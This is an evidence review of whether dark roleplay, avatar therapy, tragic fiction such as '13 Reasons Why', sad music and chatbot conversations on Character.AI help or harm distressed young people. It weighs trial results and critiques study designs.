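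The research has not advanced much beyond such cases. *Mastering Your Dragons* presents five more, involving people aged 7 to 19 with problems such as anxiety, depression and nightmares. Billieux, Fournier and colleagues (2025), in *Can playing Dungeons and Dragons be good for you?*, registered an exploratory pilot programme aimed at social anxiety and problematic online gaming. The case studies show that a therapist can run the game with a distressed teenager, but not that the game itself relieves distress. Both the therapy and the ordinary game also bring the teenager together with other people, which may matter more to a lonely player than the plot.

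### Avatar therapy

Avatar therapy, in which patients confront a hostile character on a screen, has much better evidence. It treats psychosis, in which people lose touch with reality and may hear voices that nobody else hears, often threatening and insulting them. About a quarter of people with psychotic conditions still hear voices despite treatment.

The British psychiatrist Julian Leff invented avatar therapy in 2008. The patient first uses a computer to design an avatar, with a face and a voice to match the voice that troubles them most. They then sit facing the avatar while the therapist watches by camera from another room. When the therapist speaks as the avatar, software converts the speech into the avatar's voice and moves its lips. The therapist can also coach the patient in an ordinary voice.

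In roughly the first three sessions, the avatar repeats word for word the insults the patient usually hears. The therapist encourages the patient to answer back, for instance by telling the avatar that they will no longer put up with its threats. From about the fourth session, the avatar gradually becomes less hostile and acknowledges the patient's good qualities. Patients take home recordings of the dialogues to play when they hear the voice.

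*AVATAR therapy for auditory verbal hallucinations in people with psychosis* (Craig, Rus-Calafell and colleagues, 2018) randomly assigned 150 adults in London, whose voices had persisted for at least a year, to six weekly sessions of either avatar therapy or supportive counselling. Before treatment, both groups averaged about 30 on a 44-point scale of voice severity. At 12 weeks, the averages were 22.8 after avatar therapy and 27.5 after counselling. Adjusted for starting scores, the difference was 3.8 points, a reported effect size of 0.8.

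That figure matches the difference divided by the spread of scores before treatment, which was narrow because everybody had severe symptoms. By 12 weeks the scores had spread out, and dividing by that wider spread gives about 0.4. The wider spread also suggests that patients' responses varied greatly. Seven people in the avatar group had heard no voices in the previous week, compared with two in the counselling group. Some of the difference between the groups may be due to the therapists, because experienced clinicians gave the avatar therapy while graduate assistant psychologists gave the counselling.

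*Digital AVATAR therapy for distressing voices in psychosis* (Garety, Edwards and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger trial, AVATAR2, with 345 adults at four British sites. The trial compared usual care alone with usual care plus either a brief version of the therapy (six sessions) or an extended version (12 sessions). The second half of the extended version connected the voice with the patient's life, including any abuse or bullying.

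Both trials measured distress about the voices on the same 20-point scale. The table shows how many points lower distress was after avatar therapy than in the comparison group. The first measurement was at 12 weeks in Craig and colleagues' trial and at 16 weeks in AVATAR2.

| Treatment and comparison | At the end of treatment | Twelve weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| Six sessions, compared with counselling (Craig and colleagues) | 2.34 (0.42 to 4.26) | 1.77 (−0.28 to 3.81) |
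| Brief version, compared with usual care (AVATAR2) | 1.05 (0.00 to 2.11) | 0.62 (−0.68 to 1.91) |
| Extended version, compared with usual care (AVATAR2) | 1.60 (0.06 to 3.13) | 1.06 (−0.59 to 2.70) |

(The ranges are 95% confidence intervals for the first trial and 96.5% intervals for AVATAR2, which allowed for testing two versions.)

In AVATAR2, the effect sizes at the end of treatment were 0.38 for the brief version and 0.58 for the extended one. Twelve weeks later they had fallen to 0.22 and 0.38, and both could be due to chance. The confidence intervals for these later results also include effects as large as the earlier ones, so the benefit may have shrunk without disappearing. At 28 weeks, the extended version still reduced how often patients heard voices (effect size 0.43).

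In the earlier trial, the gap narrowed because patients who had counselling went on improving after it ended, while those who had avatar therapy kept their gains. Perhaps avatar therapy works faster and counselling catches up. But the trial had no untreated group, so nobody can tell how much either group would have improved without treatment.

*AVATAR therapy for medication-resistant auditory hallucination in patients with psychosis* pools six randomised trials with 675 patients. Voices were 2.97 points less severe after avatar therapy than after other care (95% confidence interval 1.90 to 4.03). This is fairly good evidence of at least a short-term benefit.

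Only 58% of patients finished the extended version, compared with 82% for the brief version, and Garety and colleagues suggest that the work on past trauma may have put some people off. The extended version also did not significantly reduce trauma symptoms at 16 weeks. Patients in the extended group had 30 serious adverse events, mostly hospital admissions and referrals to crisis teams, compared with 14 in each of the other groups. Two patients in the extended group died. An independent committee judged that neither death was related to the therapy and that none of the other events definitely was, but it could not rule out a link in six cases across the two therapy groups. More sessions gave therapists more chances to record problems, which may explain part of the excess. Even so, the figures are a reason for caution about bringing a vulnerable person's past abuse into a conversation with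 a hostile character.

These results don't transfer easily to a teenager with a chatbot. The patients were adults with psychosis confronting a voice that already troubled them every day. A trained therapist controlled everything the avatar said and could change its tone as soon as the patient struggled. In AVATAR2, the dialogue took only about 10 minutes of a session lasting more than an hour, with the rest spent preparing for it and discussing it afterwards.

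The trials also don't show whether the avatar has to soften for the therapy to work, because neither compared an avatar that softened with one that kept insulting the patient. Patients might have benefited mainly from hearing the insults safely or from practising a reply. That question matters for any character who plays a bully. Garety and colleagues were preparing to develop AI-powered avatars to conduct the dialogues, partly so that patients could practise between sessions. Those avatars would at least start from a tested treatment plan, unlike a user's own bully character.

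### Play that changes and play that repeats

Children often act out frightening events without a therapist. The American psychiatrist Lenore Terr drew attention to this after studying children from Chowchilla, California, whom kidnappers had taken from a school bus in 1976 and held underground. She argued that some traumatised children play in a way that does them no good. *Post-Traumatic Play in Child Victims of Adverse Childhood Experiences* lists the features she identified:

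- The child repeats the game compulsively, until someone asks them to stop or they come to understand how it relates to what happened.
- The child is unaware of that connection while playing.
- The game copies the event closely or alters it only in simple ways, as when the child plays the attacker.
- The game does not relieve anxiety, as ordinary play does.

Violence is not on the list. A child who crashes the same toy car over and over and grows more tense fits the description, but a child who stages a different battle every afternoon and is cheerful afterwards does not.

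Terr's account implies that such play can entrench distress. *Post-Traumatic Play in Child Victims of Adverse Childhood Experiences* suggests this may happen because the play briefly eases the child's tension, and the relief strengthens a habit that solves nothing. *Psychotherapy of a 10-year-old Afghani refugee with post-traumatic stress disorder* adds that children resort to this solitary, repeated play more when they feel helpless and alone in a violent environment. If so, the repetition may be as much a sign of how bad things are at home as a cause of further distress.

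*Perspective to Practice* describes play therapy in which the therapist watches the child re-enact the event and guides the child towards a version in which they have some power. This is like rescripting, except that the child uses toys.

Some evidence suggests that children's play changes during treatment. *Change during Psychotherapy through Sand Play Tray in Children* followed sexually abused children who built scenes in a sand tray as part of therapy. At first their scenes were full of violence and danger, and the children often hesitated, fell silent or broke off. Later the scenes became safer and more orderly, with figures who could stand up to threats. But the children may have played more hopefully because they were recovering, so the change in their scenes does not show that the play helped them recover.

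Evidence for the distinction is weak and comes mainly from clinicians' descriptions of children they treated. Attempts to measure the distinction are at an early stage. *Post-Traumatic Play in Child Victims of Adverse Childhood Experiences*, for instance, is a pilot study that coded signs of post-traumatic play while children acted out attachment stories, which are short scenes about a child and a caregiver.

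The definition also makes it hard to tell whether repetition is harmful. It includes failure to relieve anxiety, so a repetitive game that calms a child no longer counts as a clear case. Researchers would have to record how much a child's play repeats, measure distress separately and see whether repetition predicts distress months later. The same test would suit teenagers who return to one story every night, since repetition alone does not show whether they enjoy the scene or feel unable to stop.

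## Reading and watching dark stories

Far more teenagers watch bleak series, read tragic novels or play sad songs than act out scenes with a therapist. They do so without a guide, and the characters don't answer back. Most of the research on such stories concerns suicide. Some portrayals of suicide may lead a small number of young people to kill themselves, while true accounts of people who came through a suicidal crisis slightly reduce suicidal thoughts. A dark subject alone therefore doesn't make a story harmful.

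### Suicide in fiction

The Werther effect, named for the hero of Goethe's novel, is a rise in suicides after a media portrayal of suicide. The Papageno effect is the opposite, a fall in suicides, and is named for a character in Mozart's *The Magic Flute* whom three boys talk out of killing himself.

The evidence of harm is stronger for news than for fiction. *Systematic review and meta-analyses of suicidal outcomes following fictional portrayals of suicide* (Niederkrotenthaler, Kirchner and colleagues, 2021) cites the same team's earlier finding that suicides rise by 8% to 18% in the one to two months after the media report a celebrity's suicide. For fiction, the team found only six usable studies of suicides and six of suicide attempts.

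The reviewers considered only two of the six studies of suicides sound enough for their main analysis. Both were about the Netflix series *13 Reasons Why*, and two of the reviewers had led them. Together, the studies found 18% more suicides among young people than expected (95% confidence interval 9% to 27%). For suicide attempts, the two best studies gave an average rise of 33%, but the interval ran from a 16% fall to a 109% rise.

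The four weaker studies of suicides covered very different stories, and only one found an increase. That study examined *Tod eines Schülers* ("Death of a Student"), a West German series about the suicide of a 19-year-old. Arendt, Scherr and colleagues report in *Investigating harmful and helpful effects of watching season 2* (2019) that suicides by the method in the series rose among men aged 15 to 29 after the first broadcast, and rose again, though less, after a repeat the following year. The second rise makes coincidence less likely. Researchers found no clear rise after *The Befrienders*, a BBC series about a suicide prevention service.

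All these studies compare totals for a whole population before and after a broadcast, so they can't show whether the people who died had watched the programme.

### The dispute over "13 Reasons Why"

The first season of Netflix's *13 Reasons Why*, released at the end of March 2017, is about why a 17-year-old, Hannah Baker, killed herself. Suicide prevention organisations objected that it showed her death graphically, made asking for help look futile and suggested that a suicide might do other people good. Netflix later removed the scene of her death.

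An American study by Jeffrey Bridge and colleagues found that suicides among boys aged 10 to 17 rose after the release and stayed high for the rest of the year. A news page from the hospital Labette Health gives their estimate as nearly 200 additional deaths and reports that suicides had already risen in the month before the release.

Romer (2020), in *Reanalysis of the Bridge et al. study of suicide*, doubted the result for two reasons. If viewers were imitating Hannah, the rise should have been larger among girls. Suicides among boys had also been climbing steeply since 2016, and Romer thought the original analysis had not allowed for this. After removing the national trend from the same data, Romer found that the rise among boys was no larger in April than in March, with no effect in later months. Among girls there was a small rise in April alone, which could be due to chance.

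Bridge and colleagues replied that the advertising could have caused the rise in March. In *Reanalysis of the effects of “13 Reasons Why”* (2020), Romer answered that contagion researchers would not expect a trailer to do as much damage as the series.

Niederkrotenthaler and Mark Sinyor, who led the two studies in the meta-analysis, partly dealt with this problem by treating the month before release separately in their data. That keeps March from distorting the comparison, but it doesn't explain why suicides rose that month. The strongest evidence for a real effect is that Sinyor's study also found a rise in Canada, which an unrelated change in the United States would not explain. The first season probably contributed to some deaths, but the evidence is weaker than the interval of 9% to 27% suggests.

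Monthly totals can also hide effects. If a series harms some viewers and helps others, the harm and benefit partly cancel out, as Romer told Medical Xpress (2020). Researchers need to follow individual viewers to separate the two effects.

### Viewers who finished and viewers who stopped

Arendt, Romer and their colleagues did this with the second season. They surveyed 729 Americans aged 18 to 29, mostly women, shortly before its release in May 2018 and again about a month afterwards. By the second survey, 290 had watched none of the season, 225 had watched part of it and 214 had finished it. Most of those who stopped partway had seen only four of the 13 episodes.

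Viewers who stopped partway scored higher on suicide risk than the other two groups, even after the researchers adjusted for each person's score before the release. The gap was about a quarter of a point on a 1-to-5 scale. These viewers were also less optimistic and less inclined to help a suicidal acquaintance.

Students who finished the season reported less self-harm and fewer suicidal thoughts than students who had watched none of it. The researchers had not expected this result for students, who were at higher risk than the other participants. When the researchers compared finishers with more closely matched non-viewers, the difference in self-harm remained, but the difference in suicidal thoughts could have been due to chance.

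Arendt and colleagues suggest that the ending may have helped. In the last episode, Hannah's mother tells Hannah's friend Clay that staying alive is always better than ending one's life, and Clay then talks a classmate out of a school shooting. Someone who stopped after four episodes would have seen the characters' distress but neither of these scenes.

That explanation is plausible, but the comparison can't establish it because the viewers chose how much to watch. A woman whose boyfriend left her a week after the first survey might lose interest in the series and also become more suicidal, without either causing the other. The researchers matched people on age, education, earlier suicidal thoughts and similar characteristics, but they could not match them on events after the first survey. Another viewer may have stopped because the series upset her, in which case stopping may have protected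 her from something worse. The students who finished may already have been recovering, and so have found the subject easier to bear.

Two studies of adolescents who had watched the first season had similarly conflicting results. One, in Brazil, found that mood worsened among those who had been suicidal beforehand. The other, in Brazil and the United States, found that decreases in suicidal thoughts were more common than increases among such viewers. But the second study included only people who had finished the season, and both relied on viewers' memories of how they had felt before watching.

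A randomized experiment would settle the matter, but the sociologist Anna Mueller told WHYY that one would be unethical because the series could harm some people (*Does watching '13 Reasons Why' help some viewers?*). Uhls, Felt and colleagues (2021) attempted one with 13- to 17-year-olds in *Investigating Viewership of Season 3 of "13 Reasons Why"*, but they excluded anyone who had seriously considered suicide, and the third season is mainly about sexual assault and bullying.

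Of the 157 teenagers who completed both of the experiment's surveys, 33 had not watched the season as asked, and 18 had watched it when they were not supposed to. The researchers moved these 51 into the group that matched what they had done, so group membership again depended partly on the teenagers' own choices. Viewers talked about suicide more often than non-viewers did. That could be a good sign, since a worried teenager may get help by talking, but it could also include co-rumination.

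Netflix's warning before the second season doesn't seem to have put many people off. Among people who had wanted to see the season and knew it was out, 94% of those who saw the warning watched at least some of the season, compared with 74% of those who didn't. Arendt and colleagues suggest that the warning may have worked as an advertisement. A simpler explanation is that Netflix showed it at the start of the first episode, so many people would have seen it only because they had already started watching.

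### Stories of recovery

Researchers can ethically assign people to read hopeful stories, so the evidence for the Papageno effect comes mainly from randomised trials. *Effects of media stories of hope and recovery on suicidal ideation* (Niederkrotenthaler, Till and colleagues, 2022) combined eight such trials, with 2,350 adults in total. In a typical trial, some people read a newspaper article about a man who got through a suicidal crisis with the help of a crisis line, while the others read about residents annoyed by a local building project.

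The table shows the differences in suicidal thoughts, in standard deviations. A negative number means fewer suicidal thoughts after the story of recovery.

| Participants and stories | Trials | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable people, stories by someone who had recovered | 6 | −0.22 (−0.39 to −0.04) |
| All participants, the same stories | 6 | −0.06 (−0.24 to 0.11) |
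| Vulnerable people, also including stories from peers or professionals | 8 | −0.13 (−0.28 to 0.01) |

The benefit for vulnerable people is small, but in most of the trials it came from a few minutes of reading or viewing. The trials measured it at times ranging from immediately afterwards to four weeks later. "Vulnerable" often meant only that someone had more suicidal thoughts than the average participant, so many of these people were probably not in crisis. The stories did not clearly make anyone more willing to seek help.

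*Effects of suicide prevention videos developed by and targeting adolescents* (Braun, Till and colleagues, 2021) tested a video on 299 people aged 14 to 19 in Vienna. High school students made the video, in which a 17-year-old boy describes his suicidal crisis and the teacher, friends and professionals who helped him through it. The control group watched the same boy talk about food and exercise.

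Immediately afterwards, suicidal thoughts had fallen slightly further in the group that watched the story of recovery than in the control group, by 0.09 points on a scale from 1 to 6. The gap was the same four weeks later, but the estimate was less precise, so chance could explain it. Braun and colleagues write that the effect did not last, though a larger trial might have shown that it did. The video also lowered the teenagers' mood a little, but this had passed by four weeks, when they were still slightly more willing than the control group to seek professional help. The findings were similar among participants under 18, although there were only 82 of them.

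These trials used true stories with a clear message, which dark fiction seldom has. However, *Social Media Influencers and the Papageno Effect* (2025) lists fictional films among the media in which researchers have found a protective effect. The control groups in the trials that Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues combined saw nothing about suicide, so the results show that a hopeful story is better for vulnerable people than an unrelated one. The trials did not test whether changing a tragic ending to a hopeful one would help them.

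### Sad music, horror and violent games

Some adolescents say they enjoy sad roleplay, and many people choose songs that match a low mood. *Associations between Film Preferences and Risk Factors for Suicide* summarises mood management theory, which holds that people choose media to reach a more pleasant mood or to keep their current one. It is less obvious why anyone would want to keep a sad mood.

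*Sad as a Matter of Evidence* suggests that people with depression find sad material rewarding because it confirms how they already see themselves. The evidence for this is indirect. For example, people with depression use sad music to ruminate, and people with depressive tendencies expect some benefit from it, such as thinking about past events. If the explanation is right, a depressed teenager may be drawn to the stories most likely to keep them brooding.

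Young people with depressive tendencies speak more favorably of music that matches their mood. Six of the seven interviewed for *Music Use for Mood Regulation* used it, and the researchers thought it often helped them cope with feeling low without changing the feeling. One participant was "still sad but it's less heavy and it's like someone understands". This is much like talking to a sympathetic listener, which brings people relief but not recovery.

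Experiments on sad music have produced conflicting results. *Efficacy and Outcomes of a Music-Based Emotion Regulation Mobile App* describes a web experiment in which people felt more depressed after listening to sad music they had chosen, and less depressed after happy music. In a partial replication, sad music reduced depressed mood in participants who had first watched a video clip that put them in a bad mood. Sad music may lower the mood of someone who feels fine but help someone who already feels low. The bad mood produced by the clip may also have faded quickly regardless of the music.

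The evidence on adolescents is mostly self-report. *Extreme Metal Music and Anger Processing* describes research in which people aged 15 to 25 said that immersing themselves in sadness through music helped them process it and feel better. But *Efficacy and Outcomes of a Music-Based Emotion Regulation Mobile App* describes a study of adolescents in which music improved mood most when the listeners were happy or bored, and less when they were angry or sad. Some preferred angry music when they were in a bad mood, which seemed to limit the benefit.

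One theory is that horror viewers practise being afraid while they are safe, and so learn to manage fear elsewhere. Studies of why people enjoy horror don't test this. In *The role of excitement and enjoyment through subjective evaluation of horror film scenes*, Kiss, Deak and colleagues (2024) had 558 people rate short scenes and found that disgust made the scenes less enjoyable but no less exciting. To test the practice theory, researchers would have to track how viewers cope with frightening situations in their own lives.

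Horror can also have unpleasant after-effects. *(Why) Do You Like Scary Movies?* reviews a study of 530 papers in which students described their experiences of horror films. About 46% reported disturbed sleep and 75% reported anxiety. The students may have chosen to write about the films that frightened them most, so these figures probably overstate how often an ordinary horror film has these effects.

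Violent games may improve a player's mood without making the player less aggressive. *Why do habitual violent video game players believe in the cathartic effects of violent video games?* argues that players feel better after a game and mistake this for a drop in aggression, which would explain why catharsis theory appeals to them. The researchers expected players of violent games to report more aggressive feelings than players of other games, before playing, afterwards or both. A teenager who feels better after a violent game may still be just as angry with the person who hurt them.

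### Why one story affects people differently

Identifying with a character seems to strengthen a story's effect, whether good or bad. In *Suicide in Films*, Till and Niederkrotenthaler showed 154 non-suicidal Austrians either a film about suicide, a censored version of it or a drama without a suicide. The viewers' mood fell and their depression scores rose, especially among those who identified more with the main character. In Braun's trial, by contrast, teenagers who identified more with the boy who recovered had fewer suicidal thoughts afterwards.

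Neither result proves that identification was the cause, since people who identify with a character may differ in other ways from those who don't. However, evidence from news reports also suggests that identification matters. In a 2021 review, Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues note that suicides do not rise after the suicide of a famous person whom the public regards as a villain.

The Austrian film study also shows why a single measure of distress can mislead. The viewers were sadder and tenser after the film, but more satisfied with their lives and less suicidal. They may have compared their own lives with the characters' and felt better off. The three groups did not differ in any relevant way, so the general sadness of the films probably lowered their mood, rather than the suicide. Censorship did not help these viewers, though it might matter more to someone who is already suicidal.

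The viewer's earlier state probably matters most for stories about suicide. Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues report in their 2022 review that stories of suicide are particularly harmful to vulnerable people, but they also found that stories of recovery helped these people most. They suggest that people who have been suicidal may identify more strongly with the person in the story or find it more useful. But Braun and colleagues found no sign that the effect of their video depended on how vulnerable the teenagers were.

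There is less evidence about endings. *(Why) Do You Like Scary Movies?* reports that viewers in an early experiment liked suspenseful programmes more when the plot was resolved, but this doesn't show that they felt less distressed afterwards. For stories about suicide, the best reason to think the ending matters is the contrast between the first season of *13 Reasons Why* and the stories of recovery. But these also differ in many other ways, including length, realism and how graphic they are, so their different effects can't be attributed to the ending alone.

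## What studies of chatbot users show

The clearest test of dark roleplay would assign adolescents at random to write dark stories with a chatbot or to do something else, then measure their distress within the hour and again weeks later. Research on chatbot users answers parts of that question. Experiments suggest that people often feel better just after telling a chatbot about a bad experience, but telling a chatbot what happened is not the same as acting out a story. Studies of Character.AI users do cover dark stories, but they can't separate what the stories did to people from what drove people to the stories. (Researchers also test chatbots by posing as troubled teenagers, which shows how a chatbot replies but not how a real user fares.)

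### Venting to a chatbot

*AI as your ally* (Hu, Chua and colleagues, 2025) compared venting to a chatbot with venting in a journal. Its 150 participants did both, a week apart, in varying order so that the order could not explain the result. They were undergraduates who recalled a frustrating experience with another person, according to *When No One's Around to Listen*, an account from Singapore Management University, where the lead author was a doctoral student. In one session they spent ten minutes telling Snapchat's chatbot, My AI, about the experience, and in the other they typed their thoughts into a Word document. The researchers asked them to write to the chatbot as if texting a friend (Dolan, 2024, *AI-assisted venting can boost psychological well-being, study suggests*).

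After each session the students answered questions about their emotions, stress, loneliness and sense of support. They were less angry, frustrated and afraid after talking to the chatbot than after writing in the journal. Sadness and stress did not differ significantly between the two, and students did not feel less lonely or better supported after using the chatbot.

Hu and colleagues had no session in which students sat quietly, so their result doesn't necessarily contradict the punching-bag experiment, in which people who vented ended up angrier than people who sat quietly. The chatbot may have calmed the students, or ten minutes alone with a document may have kept them angry. Unlike a punching bag, the chatbot also replied, and the researchers think its immediate, personal replies made students feel heard. The replies might equally have distracted students from the quarrel or suggested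 another way of looking at it, and the experiment doesn't show which explanation is right.

The sadness result matters more for dark roleplay than the anger result because many of the stories are about loss. Dolan suggests that students may have chosen to recall events that stirred up intense feelings, which would leave little sadness to relieve. If so, the experiment provides almost no evidence about grieving teenagers. The lead author, Meilan Hu, told Dolan that the study was too short to show any long-term benefit.

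Hu then tested whether it matters who people think is listening (*Emotional Support through AI*, 2026). In the experiment, 279 people vented either to what they knew was an AI or to what they believed was a human, but an AI wrote all the replies. Both groups became less stressed and less lonely and felt better supported, to a similar degree. People can apparently get this kind of relief without believing a person is there, which is relevant to users who know that a character is fictional. But everyone vented, so some of the improvement might have come with time anyway. That may also be why loneliness fell here but not in the earlier study, which compared the chatbot with a journal.

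Other experiments also suggest that talking to a chatbot reduces loneliness, at least for the minutes after a conversation. In one of the studies in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), people who had just talked to an AI companion had an average loneliness score of 25.6, compared with 36.9 in a control group (an effect size of 0.40). The researchers measured loneliness only at the end, because asking about it beforehand might have prompted people to think about it.

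*How Consistent Friendlike Conversation with AI Companions Influences Our Attitudes and Perceptions* compared repeated friendly chats with journaling in 52 people who did both. Their self-esteem was slightly lower after the chats than after journaling (an effect size of 0.29), but this difference is doubtful. The Bayes factor was 1.06, which means that the data fit a difference barely better than no difference. No other measure of well-being differed.

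The severity of the upsetting experience may matter too. Raveendhran and Foulk (2026) argue that people expect little feeling from an AI, and that this low expectation can make its support more effective after minor unpleasant experiences. Their argument covers experiences such as dealing with a rude classmate, but there is no reason to assume that it extends to abuse at home.

### Coping after the conversation ends

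A chatbot can make two people feel equally better but leave one less prepared for the next bad moment. *How emotional response styles of generative AI companions shape adaptive emotion regulation* describes an experiment in which people were put in a bad mood and then talked to an AI. For some, the AI replied in an "adaptive" style, intended to help them manage their emotions. For the others, it offered reassurance. Later, when both groups felt bad again, they did a task without the AI. The table gives their average negative feelings at each stage.

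| Stage | Adaptive replies | Reassuring replies |
|---|---|---|
| Before the experimenters upset them | 2.23 | 2.37 |
| After the experimenters upset them | 4.85 | 4.85 |
| After talking to the AI | 3.18 | 3.24 |
| Before the task without the AI | 4.48 | 4.48 |
| After the task without the AI | 3.49 | 3.77 |

Talking to the AI reduced distress by almost the same amount in both groups, 1.67 points with adaptive replies and 1.61 with reassurance. Without the AI, the people who had received reassurance recovered less and ended up 0.28 points more distressed than the others, about a third of a standard deviation.

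Similarly, in Nils and Rimé's experiment, comfort from listeners made people feel less alone but did not help them recover. A teenager who rates a comforting character as helpful may be right that it helped that evening, yet have learned nothing to use the next day.

The experiment doesn't show that reassurance harms anyone. It had no group that went without the AI from the start, so the adaptive replies may have improved later coping while reassurance had no effect on it. It also covered only one sequence of tasks, and the gap between the groups might grow or disappear over months of nightly use.

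### Well-being among Character.AI users

None of these experiments involved a dark story. *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence on people who write them, though all were adults. The researchers surveyed 1,131 Americans who had used Character.AI for more than a month and talked to at least three characters. Of these, 237 also donated chat histories, totalling 4,664 conversations and 464,687 messages. One language model summarised each conversation, and another sorted the summaries into topics.

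"Risky and dark roleplay" appeared in 30.7% of the donated conversations. Emotional and social support appeared in 80.3% and romantic roleplay in 68.0%, which means that many conversations had more than one topic.

Zhang and colleagues give three examples of the dark category: an absurd argument that descends into insults, a romance that turns to murder, and a discussion of the illegal drug trade. Only the romance is clearly dark roleplay. Some dark stories were probably classified elsewhere, because one example of "emotional support" is a user wanting the strength to carry on a legacy during an ongoing conflict, which sounds more like a war story than a confession. The 30.7% is therefore a poor estimate of how common dark roleplay is, even among these adults.

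The main analyses did not test whether people who wrote dark stories were better or worse off. They related well-being to companionship, meaning the use of chatbots for emotional or personal connection. Six questions measured well-being, covering life satisfaction, pleasant and unpleasant feelings, loneliness, support and belonging. Zhang and colleagues identified companionship in three ways, and each time it went with lower well-being. (A negative coefficient in the table means lower well-being among people who used chatbots more for companionship, after adjustment for age, gender, relationship status and intensity of use.)

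| Sign of companionship | How common it was | Coefficient (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| The user's main reason for using chatbots | 11.8% of users | −0.48 (−0.70 to −0.25) |
| The user's description of the relationship | 51.0% of users | −0.32 (−0.47 to −0.17) |
| The share of donated conversations | 92.9% of donors had at least one | −0.27 (−0.46 to −0.09) |

In the full sample, people who used chatbots more intensively reported higher well-being, but this did not hold among those who donated their chats.

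Reverse causation could explain at least some of the link, since lonely people have more reason to look for a companion. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this, and their results make it likely, because people with fewer friends and relatives to confide in were more likely to use chatbots mainly for companionship. The questionnaire may also account for part of the link. Half of its well-being questions concern loneliness, support and belonging, and someone who wants a companion for lack of friends will score lower on all three.

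Two further findings are tentative. The link with lower well-being was stronger among people who used chatbots intensively and among those who were more willing to disclose personal matters to them. Both patterns appeared when the researchers grouped users by their main reason for using chatbots, but neither was statistically clear when they grouped users by how they described the relationship. Of the most revealing conversations, 60.8% involved emotional distress and 18.0% involved suicidal thoughts, which suggests another explanation for the link with disclosure. People in that state have more to disclose, and they would have low well-being whether or not they told a chatbot about it.

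In the study, having a small social circle mattered about as much for people who used chatbots for companionship as for others, which gives little support to the hope that chatbots make up for missing friends. *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students* offers a reason why chatbots might help people more if they already have support. A student can use a chatbot to work out what to tell a helpful family, but a student without one may have nobody to tell. This hypothesis concerns students who look for support, and the results from Zhang and colleagues' adults do not clearly confirm it.

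Many of the adults described benefits. One used the chatbot to think through worries and liked regenerating its replies to "hear a bunch of options". People seem to benefit most from a new interpretation of what happened, so a chatbot that offers several may help if the user is willing to consider more than the most flattering one.

Participants who donated their chats had lower well-being and were more willing to disclose things to chatbots than those who kept their chats private. They could also remove passages before donating. Zhang and colleagues adjusted for some differences between donors and other participants, but this could not account for the content of any passages donors removed.

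### Replaying trauma

*Toward an Ethic of Synthetic Relationality* (Bhat, 2025) reports on an anonymous survey from January 2025, in which 344 Character.AI users described why they used the service, what had helped them and what had made them uncomfortable. Bhat sorted their answers into seven themes and placed 104 people (30.2%) under "hypersexualization and trauma reenactment". These users described sexual roleplay that grew more extreme, often in connection with unresolved trauma.

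One user said they had become addicted because they had complete control over scenes that brought back the feelings of a trauma. They called it "a desperate attempt to cope and mimic feelings of control". Another said their attitude to sexual material had become much healthier since they quit.

Patients in imagery rescripting also take control of a scene that once left them helpless, but they do so to change it. This user described recreating the feelings and did not mention changing what the scene meant. Control over a story may therefore do little good if the user uses it to relive the same experience.

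The account also resembles the repetitive play that Lenore Terr observed in traumatised children. Terr thought children might stop once they saw how their game related to the event, but this user saw the connection clearly and still felt addicted.

But neither one person's account nor the figure of 30.2% can show how often this happens. The theme behind that figure combines trauma reenactment with compulsive sexual roleplay, and Bhat does not count the two separately. She recruited partly through a Reddit forum for people recovering from Character.AI, who are the most likely to describe their use as an addiction. She placed 77.0% of the sample under loss of control and addictive behaviour, which would be a surprisingly high share of ordinary users. She collected no ages, so the number of adolescents is unknown. She also coded the answers alone, and another reader might have sorted them differently.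 Bhat fairly describes the results as a source of hypotheses.

Some survey respondents also described relief, including some who were worried about their use. One said in a single answer that a character had kept them from hurting themselves on some nights and that they were scared by how much they needed something unreal. A questionnaire that made this person choose between "helpful" and "harmful" would miss part of their experience.

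Ma, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Negotiating Digital Identities with AI Companions*, analysed 22,374 discussions from the Character.AI community on Reddit and concluded that users both perform in their stories and direct them. Directing is closer to self-distancing than performing is, so it may help more, and control might therefore work differently for different users. Ma and colleagues did not test this, and the emotional outcomes they list include attachment and embarrassment.

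### Teenagers on their own use

Two studies from Drexel University focus on teenagers. *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (Namvarpour, Brofsky and colleagues, 2026) is based on 318 posts from 291 accounts on the main Character.AI forum on Reddit, written between January 2023 and April 2025. The researchers searched for posts containing words such as "addict", "obsess", "unhealthy" and "quit", used a language model to pick out those whose writers appeared to be 13 to 17, and removed irrelevant posts by hand.

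The researchers noted why the teenagers had started, how closely their accounts matched a standard list of signs of behavioural addiction, and why some had stopped. One post could fall into several categories.

| What the teenager described | Posts | Share of the 318 |
|---|---|---|
| Frustration with their own use | 60 | 18.9% |
| Attachment to characters | 43 | 13.5% |
| Putting Character.AI before everything else | 40 | 12.6% |
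| Using it to cope with stress or distress | 39 | 12.3% |
| Losing relationships or becoming more isolated | 24 | 7.6% |
| Going back after quitting | 15 | 4.7% |
| Feeling better when using it | 13 | 4.1% |
| Using it as a creative outlet | 10 | 3.1% |

The researchers searched for posts about problems, so these percentages do not represent teenagers who use chatbots, or even those who use Character.AI. The low figure for feeling better is also unrepresentative, because someone writing a post to ask for help quitting is unlikely to praise the product in it.

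The posts describe how the teenagers think the trouble develops. One had deleted the app many times and reinstalled it whenever they felt low. Relief could entrench distress in this way, because the teenager never finds out what else might improve a bad evening. Others described giving up drawing, skipping meals or ignoring the friend who had introduced them to the app.

The order of events in one teenager's account doesn't fit that explanation as well. The teenager used Character.AI only occasionally until they began to sink into depression, then used it daily. As the teenager remembers it, the distress came first, so the heavy use may have been a symptom of it.

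Some teenagers described benefits. One had left school at 15, had seen many therapists without success and could see no reason to keep going until they found Character.AI. Several had made a character to stand in for a missing or hurtful parent, and some of them wondered whether this was healthy. A researcher could not tell from hours of use alone whether a teenager was getting through a terrible year or making it worse.

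Namvarpour and colleagues conclude that teenagers who came to rely too much on chatbots were more likely to describe emotional reasons for starting than creative ones. The counts support this, with 76 mentions of coping, loneliness or mental health and 18 of creativity or entertainment. But they had no posts from contented users to compare. Most teenagers who start for either reason could do fine, and those teenagers would not have written a post with "addict" in it.

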